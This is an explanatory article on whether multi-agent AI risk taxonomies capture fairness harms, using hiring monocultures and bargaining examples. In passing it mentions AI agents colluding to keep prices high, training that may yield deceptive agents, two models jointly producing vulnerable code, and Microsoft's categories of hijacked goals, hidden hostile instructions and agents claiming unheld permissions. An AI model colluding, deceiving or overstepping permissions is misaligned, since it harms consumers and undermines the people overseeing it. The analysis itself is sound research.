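# Whether multi-agent AI risk taxonomies capture distributive and fairness harms

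## The multi-agent risk taxonomy and the vocabulary of fairness

A multi-agent risk taxonomy classifies the ways AI systems can cause harm when several of them operate in the same environment. These taxonomies come mostly from AI safety research and borrow from game theory, complex systems research and computer security. Research on algorithmic fairness has its own vocabulary, and much of its early work examined automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and whom they disadvantaged. Both fields are relevant when several AI systems make decisions about the same people, but a category in one vocabulary may not have a counterpart in the other.

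Hiring illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that five employers each use an AI system to choose whom to interview. Each system works as intended, picking out applicants who resemble people already doing the job well. Nobody has tampered with the systems, and all five employers fill their vacancies. Yet some applicants apply to all five employers and are rejected every time. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme version, in which every company reaches the same decision about each candidate, so some candidates get interviews everywhere and others get none.

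Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, the vendor trained a model on the game results of at least fifty current employees and rated applicants who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend". It reused an applicant's game results for any further application within 330 days. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screen all ten times, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

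Employers made the final decision, so failing the screen did not always mean rejection, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so it is reasonable for Bommasani and colleagues to treat the two as equivalent. A more serious limitation is that the pymetrics models only score game results and do not plan or act. The data therefore show that the pattern is real, but not how advanced AI agents would behave.

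*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, separates the technical behaviour of a hiring tool from the outcomes of the hiring process around it. The case of the five employers needs the same separation on a larger scale, because an engineer who tests their systems one at a time will find that each one works.

### The structure of the 2025 taxonomy

The Cooperative AI Foundation published the taxonomy examined here, which has 44 authors, in February 2025. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls the taxonomy "perhaps the most comprehensive review of risks in multi-agent AI", and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still cites the taxonomy's list of risk factors when it introduces multi-agent hazards.

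Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tend to reserve the word "agent" for systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, though they concede that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. They sort failure modes (the ways a group of agents can fail) by two criteria. The first is whether people want the agents to cooperate, as in a team game, or compete, as in a market. The second is whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed.

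When people want cooperation and the agents have the same objectives, the failure is miscoordination. For example, two driving systems, one trained on American rules and the other on Indian ones, both try to make way for an ambulance but block it by pulling to different sides. When people want cooperation and the agents' objectives only partly overlap (a mixed-motive setting, in game theory), the failure is conflict. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as smaller cases such as an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. When people do not want cooperation and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion, as when the pricing algorithms of rival petrol stations keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues leave out the case of completely opposed objectives, where no agent can gain without an equal loss to the others and cooperation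 therefore has no shared benefit.

Both questions concern the agents and what people want from them. The job applicant in the opening case is not the principal of any of the five systems.

Alongside the failure modes stand seven risk factors, the mechanisms by which failures come about. They are largely independent of what the agents want.

- Information asymmetries: one party knows something that another does not. The seller of a used car knows its faults, the buyer cannot take the seller's word, and a sound car may go unsold.
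- Network effects: small changes in the agents, or in the connections between them, alter the behaviour of the whole network. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again. The share of factual questions that the model could still answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
- Selection pressures: training methods, and the choices of developers and users about which systems to keep, favour some behaviours over others. Training that pays agents for beating their rivals may produce deceptive ones.
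- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010, in which the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in fifteen minutes.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss out on joint gains, but the power to make believable promises is also a power to make believable threats. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system promised nuclear retaliation even if the leadership was dead, and left little chance to call it off.
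- Emergent agency: a collection of agents acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has. No termite can build a mound, and a colony can. Hammond and colleagues admit that this part of their work is speculative.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new routes of attack. In one study a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few of them together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while single models managed it in less than 3%.

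Several of these examples involve no AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics had yet to emerge.

Hammond and colleagues exclude from the taxonomy any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, though they add that this is no judgement on its importance. Whether this rule excludes the hiring case depends on which part of the harm one describes. One employer's system can reject a good applicant for a bad reason on its own, but the applicant is shut out of all five firms only if all five systems reject them.

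The authors also write mainly from a technical perspective, which they attribute to their own expertise and the need to keep the work manageable, and which they acknowledge is limited. They stress that the risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, a dispute may start from an information asymmetry, escalate through destabilising dynamics and then drag on because neither side can trust the other.

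That disclaimer applies to the risk factors. The failure modes come from a grid of possibilities, so they look more complete, but Hammond and colleagues also allow for failures outside them. Some failures arise because agents are incompetent or vulnerable, whatever their objectives, and they discuss these under the risk factors. A harm can therefore have a place in the taxonomy without being miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Finding a harm missing from the list also doesn't refute anything they claim. It is more useful to test how well a harm fits the categories they do supply.

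Hammond and colleagues raise fairness in a later chapter, on what multi-agent risks imply for AI ethics. They mention individual and group fairness but define neither, so the definitions have to come from other sources.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of fairness

A distributive harm is a loss or missed benefit that is objectionable partly because of who bears it. Suppose a city has to close one bus route and closes the only one serving a district where few people own cars. Some riders would have lost their bus whichever route the city closed, so the complaint is about which riders lost it.

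Allocative harm, a narrower idea, is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the term to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017 and ties it to membership of a social group. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives the example of an able pupil at a school in a poor area who gets a lower grade because the grading relies on the school's average. Such harms are comparatively easy to count because, as in this case, there is a particular pupil, grade and date.

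Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group of people in a demeaning or distorted way. A standard example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The damage is in what people come to believe, even though nobody loses a job at the moment of the search. The same system can cause both representational and allocative harm. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), a racial stereotype causes allocative harm when it leads to discrimination against loan applicants, but it is a representational harm even if every applicant gets the loan. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) cites the portrayal of Black people as inherently more criminal, which is a harm whether or not any employer acts on it.

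The distinction matters for remedies because redistributing resources can repair an allocative harm but, as *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out, not a harm that arises from social and political relations between people. The distinction is not clean, though, because representational harms often contribute to allocative ones, as *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes.

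In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five kinds of harm: allocative harms, representational harms, quality-of-service harms (a system works less well for some people), interpersonal harms and harms to society at large. These categories mostly describe what happens to people, whereas those of Hammond and colleagues describe how a failure comes about.

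In the technical literature, fairness is usually a condition that a system's decisions either meet or fail. Group fairness requires some statistic of those decisions to be equal across social groups. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice is a looser version of this requirement. It compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

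The adverse impact found in the pymetrics records depends heavily on which applications are pooled to calculate the rates. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of those from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which is well within the rule. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, as they argue US guidelines require, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They compare this to a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, which could still have equal rates overall. About 60% of the applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher than they could measure.

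Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but somebody has to decide which similarities count. Two applicants with nearly identical work records, for example, should get nearly identical scores, whatever their names. A system can meet this condition and violate the group condition, or the reverse. If an employer passes 60% of each group by lottery, it meets the group condition but ignores individual merit. An employer that scores equal records equally may still pass far fewer members of a group whose records are shorter because other employers would not hire them in the past.

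### Total harm, its spread, and who was already behind

People who call an AI system unfair may mean that it does a great deal of harm in total, that the harm falls very unequally, or that it falls on a group already at a disadvantage. An example with ten applicants and five employers shows how these differ. Each employer interviews six applicants and refuses four, and half of the applicants belong to a group that already has trouble finding work.

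| Pattern of refusals | Refusals in total | People with no interview | Interview rate, disadvantaged group | Interview rate, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each applicant gets two refusals, and every employer refuses two from each group | 20 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| The same four people each time, two from each group | 20 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| The same four people each time, all from the disadvantaged group | 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% |

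The number of refusals is the same in every case. A regulator who compares interview rates will notice the case where one group does far worse, but won't distinguish a labour market where everyone gets three interviews from one where four people get none.

The number of refusals doesn't measure harm, because a fifth refusal may hurt more than a first, particularly if it leaves someone out of work for months. Bommasani and colleagues point to research that links long unemployment to lost savings and worse health. If later refusals do hurt more, total harm rises when the same people receive all twenty refusals, even though the number of refusals stays the same. The claim that later refusals hurt more is an additional premise about how harm builds up, though it seems right to many people.

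The total benefit and how evenly it is spread can also move in opposite directions. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a theoretical model in which firms that share an algorithm may do worse than firms with separate ones, while applicants do better on average. In the paper's own simplest case, where every firm interviews the top scorers, each applicant gets the same answer from every firm, so some applicants can get no interviews even if the average improves.

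Separate evidence is needed to show that a harm falls on people who were already disadvantaged. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) reports interviews with job seekers who described instant, invisible rejections and whole careers discarded for lack of the right keywords. The interviews document what screening is like for people who face other barriers to work, but they cannot establish that the software rejects blind applicants more often than sighted ones. One participant said that it had made the search "harder for everybody", which is a claim about total harm rather than its distribution.

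The remaining term, the Pareto frontier, comes from economics and means the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If two people share out £100, a split of £50 each is on the frontier, and so is a split of £99 and £1. They are off it only if some of the money goes to neither of them. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the frontier.

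An outcome on the frontier need not have the highest total either. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose among only three plans: ten for Ann and nothing for Ben, nine each, or eight each. Eight each is off the frontier because nine each is better for both. The first plan is on the frontier because both alternatives give Ann less, although it leaves Ben with nothing and has a lower total than eight each.

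## What it takes to capture a harm, and where published taxonomies file unfairness

A taxonomy could mention people like Ben, who may end up with nothing, and still define its categories so that his case counts as a success. Mentioning a harm is therefore not enough to show that a taxonomy captures it. "Capture" could mean at least four things, which the tests below distinguish. These tests were devised for this reference and are not an established standard.

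1. Naming: does a category name the harm, in its title or its description?
2. Explanation: does the taxonomy explain how the harm arises?
3. Measurement: does the quantity that defines the category change when the harm occurs?
4. Remedy: would the listed remedies reduce the harm?

Suppose a city's taxonomy of ambulance failures includes the category "slow response". Its description mentions poor districts waiting longer than rich ones, but the city defines the category by average response time. A new dispatch system then cuts the wait in the rich half of the city from ten minutes to six and raises it in the poor half from ten to fourteen. If both halves make the same number of calls, the average stays at ten minutes. The category passes the naming test but fails the measurement test. It may also fail the remedy test, because the obvious remedy is more ambulances, and the dispatch system could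 send all of them to the rich half.

A taxonomy can also help with a harm it never names. Hammond and colleagues suggest tools for undoing an agent's actions as a way to prevent miscoordination or escalation. The same tools could restore a hospital appointment that an agent had wrongly cancelled, although Hammond and colleagues don't give unfairness as a reason for building them.

The measurement test suits some categories better than others. Miscoordination can be measured, since Hammond and colleagues say that agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome for their common goal. Conflict can be measured against the Pareto frontier. Collusion has no comparable measure, and they note that it lacks a universal definition. The risk factors are mechanisms, so the nearest equivalent test is whether an observer can infer from a mechanism's presence that the harm has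 occurred. Often the observer can't. For example, the seller of a used car knows more than the buyer whether or not the buyer ends up with a bad one.

A taxonomy that fails a test is not necessarily flawed. Hammond and colleagues set out to identify the mechanisms by which risks could emerge, so it is fair to expect more of their taxonomy on explanation than on measurement.

### Unfairness in the 2025 taxonomy, by location

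The main part of the 2025 taxonomy covers its ten categories (three failure modes and seven risk factors), and a chapter on the implications for safety, governance and ethics follows. Hammond and colleagues summarise each part in a table. The first table lists 33 instances of the categories, such as "feedback loops" under destabilising dynamics, and none of their titles mentions unfairness, inequality or discrimination. The second lists 18 topics, and the two that do, "agentic inequality" and "compounding of unfairness and bias", are both under ethics.

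Reading the text beneath the titles turns up more.

| Part of the work | Passage | What the passage mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes, conflict | Social dilemmas | Shared resources that only a few powerful actors can still reach |
| Failure modes, collusion | Markets | Firms in poorer regions that lose their place in the market, which widens regional inequality |
| Risk factors, network effects | Network rewiring | An unequal distribution of resources or power |
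| Risk factors, network effects | Homogeneity and correlated failures | Biases common to agents built on similar models |
| Risk factors, selection pressures | Dispositions from human data | Biases about sex and ethnicity |
| Implications, governance | Documentation | Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization |
| Implications, governance | Societal resilience | Subsidised access to AI, to prevent agentic inequality |
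| Implications, ethics | Agentic inequality | Disparities between people with stronger, weaker or no agents |
| Implications, ethics | Compounding of unfairness and bias | Several systems that affect the same people |

Agentic inequality means disparities that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in the agents' quality or number. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related models or data. Outcome homogenization means that the same people receive the bad outcome from many systems more often than they would if the systems made decisions independently. This pattern appears in the pymetrics records.

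Monoculture and outcome homogenization are the concepts that fit the hiring case most closely. Hammond and colleagues name them in a single sentence, as examples of correlated failures that shared tools and processes make more likely. Somewhat surprisingly, that sentence is in the governance chapter, in a paragraph arguing for better records of how models, datasets and products depend on one another. The section on network effects, the risk factor that deals with correlated failures, covers much of the same material without using either term.

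The passages on unfairness within the ten categories are mostly short. The chapter on collusion covers regional inequality in half a sentence, and the chapter on conflict mentions the few powerful actors at the end of a paragraph about the depletion of common resources. An engineer who read only these chapters would learn that unequal outcomes can accompany a failure, but little about when an unequal outcome is itself the failure.

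Searching for the word "bias" doesn't help much either, because it has more than one meaning. In the passage on human data, Hammond and colleagues move from biases about sex and ethnicity to cognitive biases, such as the mistaken belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. They are concerned with cognitive biases because these can make negotiations fail, but a negotiating agent without them could still offer women worse terms.

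Their experiment on rewritten news articles has "Falsities and Bias" in its title, but they measured only factual accuracy. If a rewrite had turned a female surgeon into a male one, and none of the ten questions about the article concerned her, the score would have stayed the same. For bias, Hammond and colleagues cite a similar 2023 experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield as showing that the process can reinforce gender stereotypes.

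Fairness also appears as a means of getting agents to cooperate. One remedy for conflict is inequity aversion, a built-in dislike of unequal results, which improved cooperation among simulated agents. People outside the group of agents benefit only if that cooperation happens to be good for them.

Where a harm is filed affects how fully it is covered. Each of the ten categories has a definition, a list of instances and research directions, and all but emergent agency have at least one case study. Hammond and colleagues classify all thirteen case studies in a grid with one column for each category. The grid could include a case of unfair treatment only under another heading, such as network effects. The two ethics topics get a paragraph each, with suggestions for research but no case study.

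The placement of unfairness in the ethics chapter does not show how important Hammond and colleagues consider it. They call their division between safety, governance and ethics "somewhat artificial", and they refer readers to the ethics chapter from the passages on network rewiring and deception. The division of labour may partly explain the placement, since Nisarg Shah led the ethics chapter and is credited with no other in the list of author roles. But other researchers may reuse only the list of categories, as the 2026 survey of agent safety benchmarks did, and they would then probably omit anything that appears only in the ethics chapter. A later section considers whether unfairness belongs in that chapter.

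### Classifying by cause and by effect

In Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, which predates the 2025 one by Hammond and colleagues, the rejected job applicant's loss would be an allocative harm. That label doesn't distinguish between rejection by one system and rejection by five. Hammond and colleagues have no category that describes what she lost. They cite Shelby and colleagues among the taxonomies with a sociotechnical approach, which they say often focus on present-day risks, and describe their own work as complementary.

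In principle, classifying every risk by both cause and effect would solve this. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *The AI Risk Repository*. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and built two classifications. The causal one records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven domains, mostly by the kind of harm.

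Several entries cover unfairness. The discrimination and toxicity domain includes "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups". The socioeconomic and environmental harm domain includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality from automation and worse jobs. Multi-agent risks have their own entry in another domain. Slattery and colleagues found them in only 7% of the frameworks, or about five of the 74.

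A researcher could therefore file the five-employer case under discrimination or under multi-agent risks, depending on whether they describe it as discrimination or stress that it takes five systems. The causal classification doesn't connect the two descriptions, because its options for who caused a risk are "human", "AI" and "other", and "AI" applies equally to one system and to five. Someone who looked up discrimination in the database might never learn that part of the harm depends on the number of systems.

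Slattery and colleagues also warn of what psychologists call jingle and jangle fallacies, in which people use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. Their example is "privacy", which may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. "Bias" is similarly ambiguous, and "monoculture", "homogeneity" and "shared blind spots" overlap enough that a search for one can miss the others. These problems make the naming test the least reliable of the four. Taxonomies also commonly pass it, because most of those that Slattery and colleagues reviewed describe risks rather than explain them.

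### A fairness entry in a taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, first published in April 2025, comes closer to having a fairness category. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues separate security failures from safety failures, and novel failures, which they consider unique to AI agents, from existing ones that agents make more serious. One of the four novel safety failures is "harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios". In their example, a company uses an AI system to manage the calendars of staff around the world. Nobody tells it whose convenience should come first, so it favours staff in the United States, and people elsewhere get worse working hours.

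This entry fully passes the naming test. It does reasonably well on explanation, because Bryan and colleagues attribute the harm to a bias in the language model combined with a lack of explicit priorities from the designers that would override it.

The measurement test is harder to judge. The failure is a difference in how the system treats its users, so the relevant quantity changes when some users lose out. But when Microsoft announced the taxonomy, its example of a safety failure was a system that gives users different quality of service "without explicit instructions to do so". Suppose a manager orders the calendar system to give American staff the best hours. An employee in Delhi has the same late calls as before, but the system is now following instructions. On that reading, the category covers departures from instructions, including inequality only when nobody asked for it.

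The entry does worst on remedies. Bryan and colleagues recommend controls in seven areas:

- the identity of agents
- their memory
- the order in which they may act
- their isolation from other systems
- the design of the user interface
- logging
- hostile instructions hidden in outside data

Logs would help staff in Delhi prove that they get the late calls, but none of the seven would produce a fairer calendar. Setting priorities explicitly, which the entry implies, helps only if the priorities are fair. Bryan and colleagues also advise designers to avoid prioritising any user in any context. A scheduler cannot follow that literally, because a call between Seattle and Delhi falls outside office hours for somebody. It could rotate the inconvenient hours, but the designers would have to get that rule about fair division from elsewhere.

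The entry is also about several users rather than several agents. A single agent could mismanage the calendar, whereas being shut out of five firms takes five decisions. The entry also covers harm to the system's users, and a job applicant doesn't use an employer's screening software the way an employee uses a calendar. However, Bryan and colleagues define safety failures broadly enough to include harm to society at large.

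The taxonomy covers bias that passes from one agent to another in a separate entry, "bias amplification", which it classifies as an existing failure. This seems inconsistent with its own definitions, which give failures in communication between agents as an example of a novel failure. The sample scenario involves one user and one agent. The user keeps expressing misogynistic views, which the agent stores and, over time, repeats back.

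Bryan and colleagues file a complaint of discrimination under yet another heading, insufficient transparency and accountability. Employees sue because they believe an AI system distributed annual rewards unfairly, and the company cannot show how the system reached its decisions because it kept no records. The failure Bryan and colleagues identify is the missing record, which would be the same failure even if the rewards had been fair.

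Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announces seven new categories:

- compromised plugins and other third-party components
- hijacked goals
- agents that claim permissions they do not have
- hostile instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- contamination of an agent's working context during a session
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
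- disclosure of a system's internal design

All seven concern security, and so do the new mitigations. The announcement speaks of additions and mentions no removal of the allocation entry.

Much of this emphasis is explained by the update's evidence, which came from twelve months of red teaming at Microsoft, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An attacker who tries to steal data has no reason to check whether staff in Delhi get the late calls, so the lack of a new fairness category is weak evidence that agents allocate things fairly. It does show how the categories added to a taxonomy can favour harms that the testing methods are good at finding.

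### Government-funded work on groups of agents

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study multi-agent risks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identified six failure modes. The department describes five kinds of failure without mentioning who bears the loss: one agent's inconsistent performance derails a complex process, communication breakdowns cascade, agents share blind spots and repeat mistakes, they fall into groupthink, or they fail to coordinate.

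Shared blind spots are the closest match for the hiring case. If five screening systems all undervalue the same kind of applicant, each will repeat the others' mistake. But the same description fits five systems that overlook the same fault in a bridge, where the distribution of the harm may not matter. It helps explain how an applicant could be rejected repeatedly, but doesn't settle whether anyone has treated her unfairly.

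Tiberio Caetano, the institute's chief scientist, summed up the study by saying, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The same doesn't automatically follow for fairness, because a system can be safe for its operator and unfair to the people it assesses.

The follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), covers agents that cross the boundaries between organisations. According to the department, it organises its analysis around three tiers of governance (singular, federated and open environments) because failures can emerge between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach. This applies to the hiring case, since no employer can see or correct what the other four have done.

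The analysis starts, though, with agents that interact with those of partners, customers, suppliers and unknown counterparties. The five screening systems could all reject the same applicant without exchanging a message. They have only the applicant in common, so an analysis of interactions between agents could miss the harm to her. In the ethics chapter of the 2025 taxonomy, however, Hammond and colleagues consider systems that affect the same people even when each decides independently.

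## Conflict, miscoordination and efficient but unequal outcomes

Unlike screening systems that never communicate, some agents will negotiate directly with each other over prices or how to share equipment, and some of the people they act for will do much worse than others. Miscoordination and conflict are the failure modes for settings where people want agents to cooperate, so they are the obvious place to look for unequal bargains. Hammond and colleagues define both as a shortfall from an outcome the agents could have achieved, precisely enough to check numerically.

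### Two kinds of shortfall

Hammond and colleagues say agents can miscoordinate only if they have the same objective, meaning that they prefer the same outcomes. Two agents on a team that wins or loses together meet this condition, but two agents competing for the same prize don't, because each prefers a different winner. People rarely agree so completely, but a company can easily give a dozen AI agents the same goal. Nearly identical goals can also count, as with two self-driving cars that have far more to lose from a crash than to gain from a risky overtake.

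When agents agree on which outcome is best, their failures to reach it are easy to count. In one set of simulations, driving systems trained on American and Indian rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

The agents all rank the outcomes in the same way, so none of them loses out to another. Any inequality falls on people outside the group, and whether it counts as a failure depends on the agents' objective. If several agents ran the ambulance dispatch system described earlier and all aimed for the lowest average response time, they could coordinate perfectly and still leave the poor half of the city waiting longer. If the city had told them to minimise the longest wait, the same arrangement could fall well short of the goal. Miscoordination can therefore cover a distributive harm, but only if the agents'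 goal already includes fairness.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could have had more without another having less. They note that many people use the word more narrowly. But their definition is narrower than ordinary usage in one respect, because it excludes every outcome on the frontier, however unequal.

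Suppose two heirs each use an agent to settle a $100,000 estate. The agents go to court, the lawyers cost $30,000, and one heir gets the remaining $70,000. This is a conflict, because a settlement of $85,000 and $15,000 would have been better for both. Now suppose instead the losing heir's agent gives in on the first day and the other heir takes the whole $100,000. There is no conflict, although the losing heir gets nothing in either case.

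The same problem affects shared resources, a standard example of conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which language models manage shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Collapse is bad for everyone who fishes. But the fish also survive if one boat takes the entire sustainable catch and the others take nothing, and no other boat can then take more unless the first takes less.

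Hammond and colleagues leave out settings where agents have completely opposed objectives, which game theorists call constant-sum. These include purely distributive disputes, where the total is fixed and only the shares are in question. Adding them to the taxonomy wouldn't help it capture unfairness, because every outcome in them is on the Pareto frontier and so none could count as a conflict. The exclusion follows from treating failure as waste, since an unfair division of a fixed total wastes no more than a fair one. But people who want agents to cooperate may also want them to share fairly.

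Extortion fits the definition of conflict awkwardly. Hammond and colleagues list it as an example, and it is one if the victim refuses to pay and the extortionist destroys the victim's files. But if the victim pays and the files survive, money has only moved from one person to another. Returning it would make the extortionist worse off, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier unless the threat itself had costs. Most people would still object to who ended up with the money and how.

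### Twelve hours on a shared computer

A small bargaining problem shows how much inequality the definition permits. Clara and David share a computer that is free for 12 hours. Clara's program finishes one job an hour, while each of David's jobs takes two hours. Each has an agent that bargains over the schedule, and each agent's payoff is the number of jobs its principal gets done, counting part-finished jobs as fractions. If *u*₁ is the payoff for Clara's agent and *u*₂ is the payoff for David's, the feasible outcomes are those where *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 12 and neither payoff is negative. If the agents can't agree, the computer stays off and both payoffs are zero. Game theorists call this outcome, (0, 0), the disagreement point.

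An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ = 12, which means no hour is idle. There are several well-known ways to choose a point on that line.

- The utilitarian rule maximises the total number of jobs. Clara is faster, so she gets every hour, and the result is (12, 0).
- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. On the frontier *u*₁ = 12 − 2*u*₂, so the product is 12*u*₂ − 2*u*₂², which is largest when *u*₂ = 3. The result is (6, 3).
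- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Clara could hope for 12 jobs and David for 6, and each can have half, so the result is again (6, 3).
- The equal-gains rule requires *u*₁ = *u*₂. Then 3*u*₁ = 12, and the result is (4, 4).

| Outcome (jobs for Clara, David) | Clara's hours | David's hours | Idle hours | Gap in jobs | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
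| (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | No |
| (6, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | No |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (5, 3) | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The outcome (5, 3) is a conflict because Clara could have used the idle hour at no cost to David. It is reasonable to call this a failure, but (5, 3) is more equal than (6, 3) and far more equal than (12, 0), which isn't a conflict. Someone who monitored the computer by counting conflicts would record the idle hour but miss the day David got nothing.

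A good reason to define failure this way is that the Pareto frontier doesn't require anyone to compare one person's payoff with another's. Suppose David reports his progress in half-jobs, so that his payoffs double. The constraint becomes *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 12, and the equal-gains rule now gives each of them 6 points, so David completes three jobs instead of four. The utilitarian rule no longer favours Clara, because every schedule without idle time has the same total. But the schedules on the frontier don't change. An engineer can therefore detect a conflict without deciding how much David's work matters compared with Clara's, which is useful in a taxonomy for people who may disagree about justice.

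The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units either, and they still give each person six hours. So we can say how to divide things without making comparisons between people, but we have to choose between rival principles, and the frontier alone doesn't determine which to choose.

Hammond and colleagues also use the word "welfare", by which they mean an aggregate measure of how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, not wellbeing. They don't specify whether this aggregate is a sum or something else. The product of the payoffs would favour (6, 3), while the lowest payoff would favour (4, 4).

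*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update their estimates by the rules of probability) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pursued gains aggressively and often rejected offers, people made concessions for the sake of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Similar aggregate results could hide these differences. An agent that accepts most offers may well complete many trades and still get a poor share of each.

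### Bargaining solutions and their starting point

A defender of the taxonomy could answer that its remedies cover unfair bargains. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on bargaining solutions to prevent conflict, citing Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky. They also cite work on how a group should divide the gains from a joint project. An agent that followed the Nash solution would never propose that Clara take all 12 hours. The conflict category could then do well on the remedy test even though it fails the measurement test.

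However, they recommend these solutions for a different reason, which is that agents may make incompatible demands when several divisions are acceptable. If Clara's agent insists on (12, 0) and David's on (4, 4), the computer stays off. Any rule that both agents follow will prevent this, including the rule that gives David nothing. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious whether a "right" solution always exists. In a footnote, they mention the literature on fair division and explain that its main approaches assume a central decision-maker. In practice, agents may settle on a division by habit, and the next section covers how unequal conventions evolve.

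A more basic difficulty is that bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point. Suppose Clara can rent another computer and finish four jobs if the talks fail, while David can't afford to. The disagreement point is now (4, 0). The Nash solution maximises (*u*₁ − 4) × *u*₂, which on the frontier equals 8*u*₂ − 2*u*₂². This is largest when *u*₂ = 2, so both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give (8, 2). Even the equal-gains rule leaves David with only two and two-thirds jobs. The shared computer is the same, but the Nash solution cuts David's hours from six to four because Clara can rent another one.

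Whether this is unfair depends partly on why Clara has the better fallback. If both had the same income and she saved while he didn't, many people would accept the result. If a lender had turned David down because of his ethnicity, the bargain would carry an earlier allocative harm into the new schedule. The formulas give the same result in both cases. The agents could agree to ignore the rented computer and bargain from (0, 0), but they would need a principle about which advantages should count, which the bargaining solution doesn't provide.

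The taxonomy also discusses fallbacks under information asymmetries, where Hammond and colleagues explain that negotiations can break down because agents are unsure of each other's fallbacks. An agent that asks for more gets a better deal if the other side accepts, but risks a refusal. They warn that more capable agents may not solve this problem, because it comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill. This is a convincing account of why deals fail, but even when each side knows the other's fallback perfectly, the side with the worse fallback can still get a worse deal.

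The frontier, as Hammond and colleagues define it, counts only what happens to agents, so it leaves out people who have no agent. Suppose Rosa also needs the computer and works as fast as Clara, but gets no hours because she has no agent to bargain for her. If she had one, and nobody had an outside alternative, the Nash solution would give Rosa, Clara and David four hours each. Counting Rosa as a party wouldn't make her exclusion a conflict, because she could gain time only if Clara or David lost it.

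Counting Rosa as a party could reveal a different harm to her if the computer is noisy, she sleeps next door, and the two agents schedule it overnight although daytime would suit Clara and David just as well. The schedule is efficient when only Clara and David are counted, but it becomes a conflict when Rosa is included, because moving it to the daytime would help her and hurt nobody. The definition can therefore cover some harms to outsiders if the analyst counts them as parties, but only harms that somebody could have avoided without making anyone worse off.

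### How agents can be unequal

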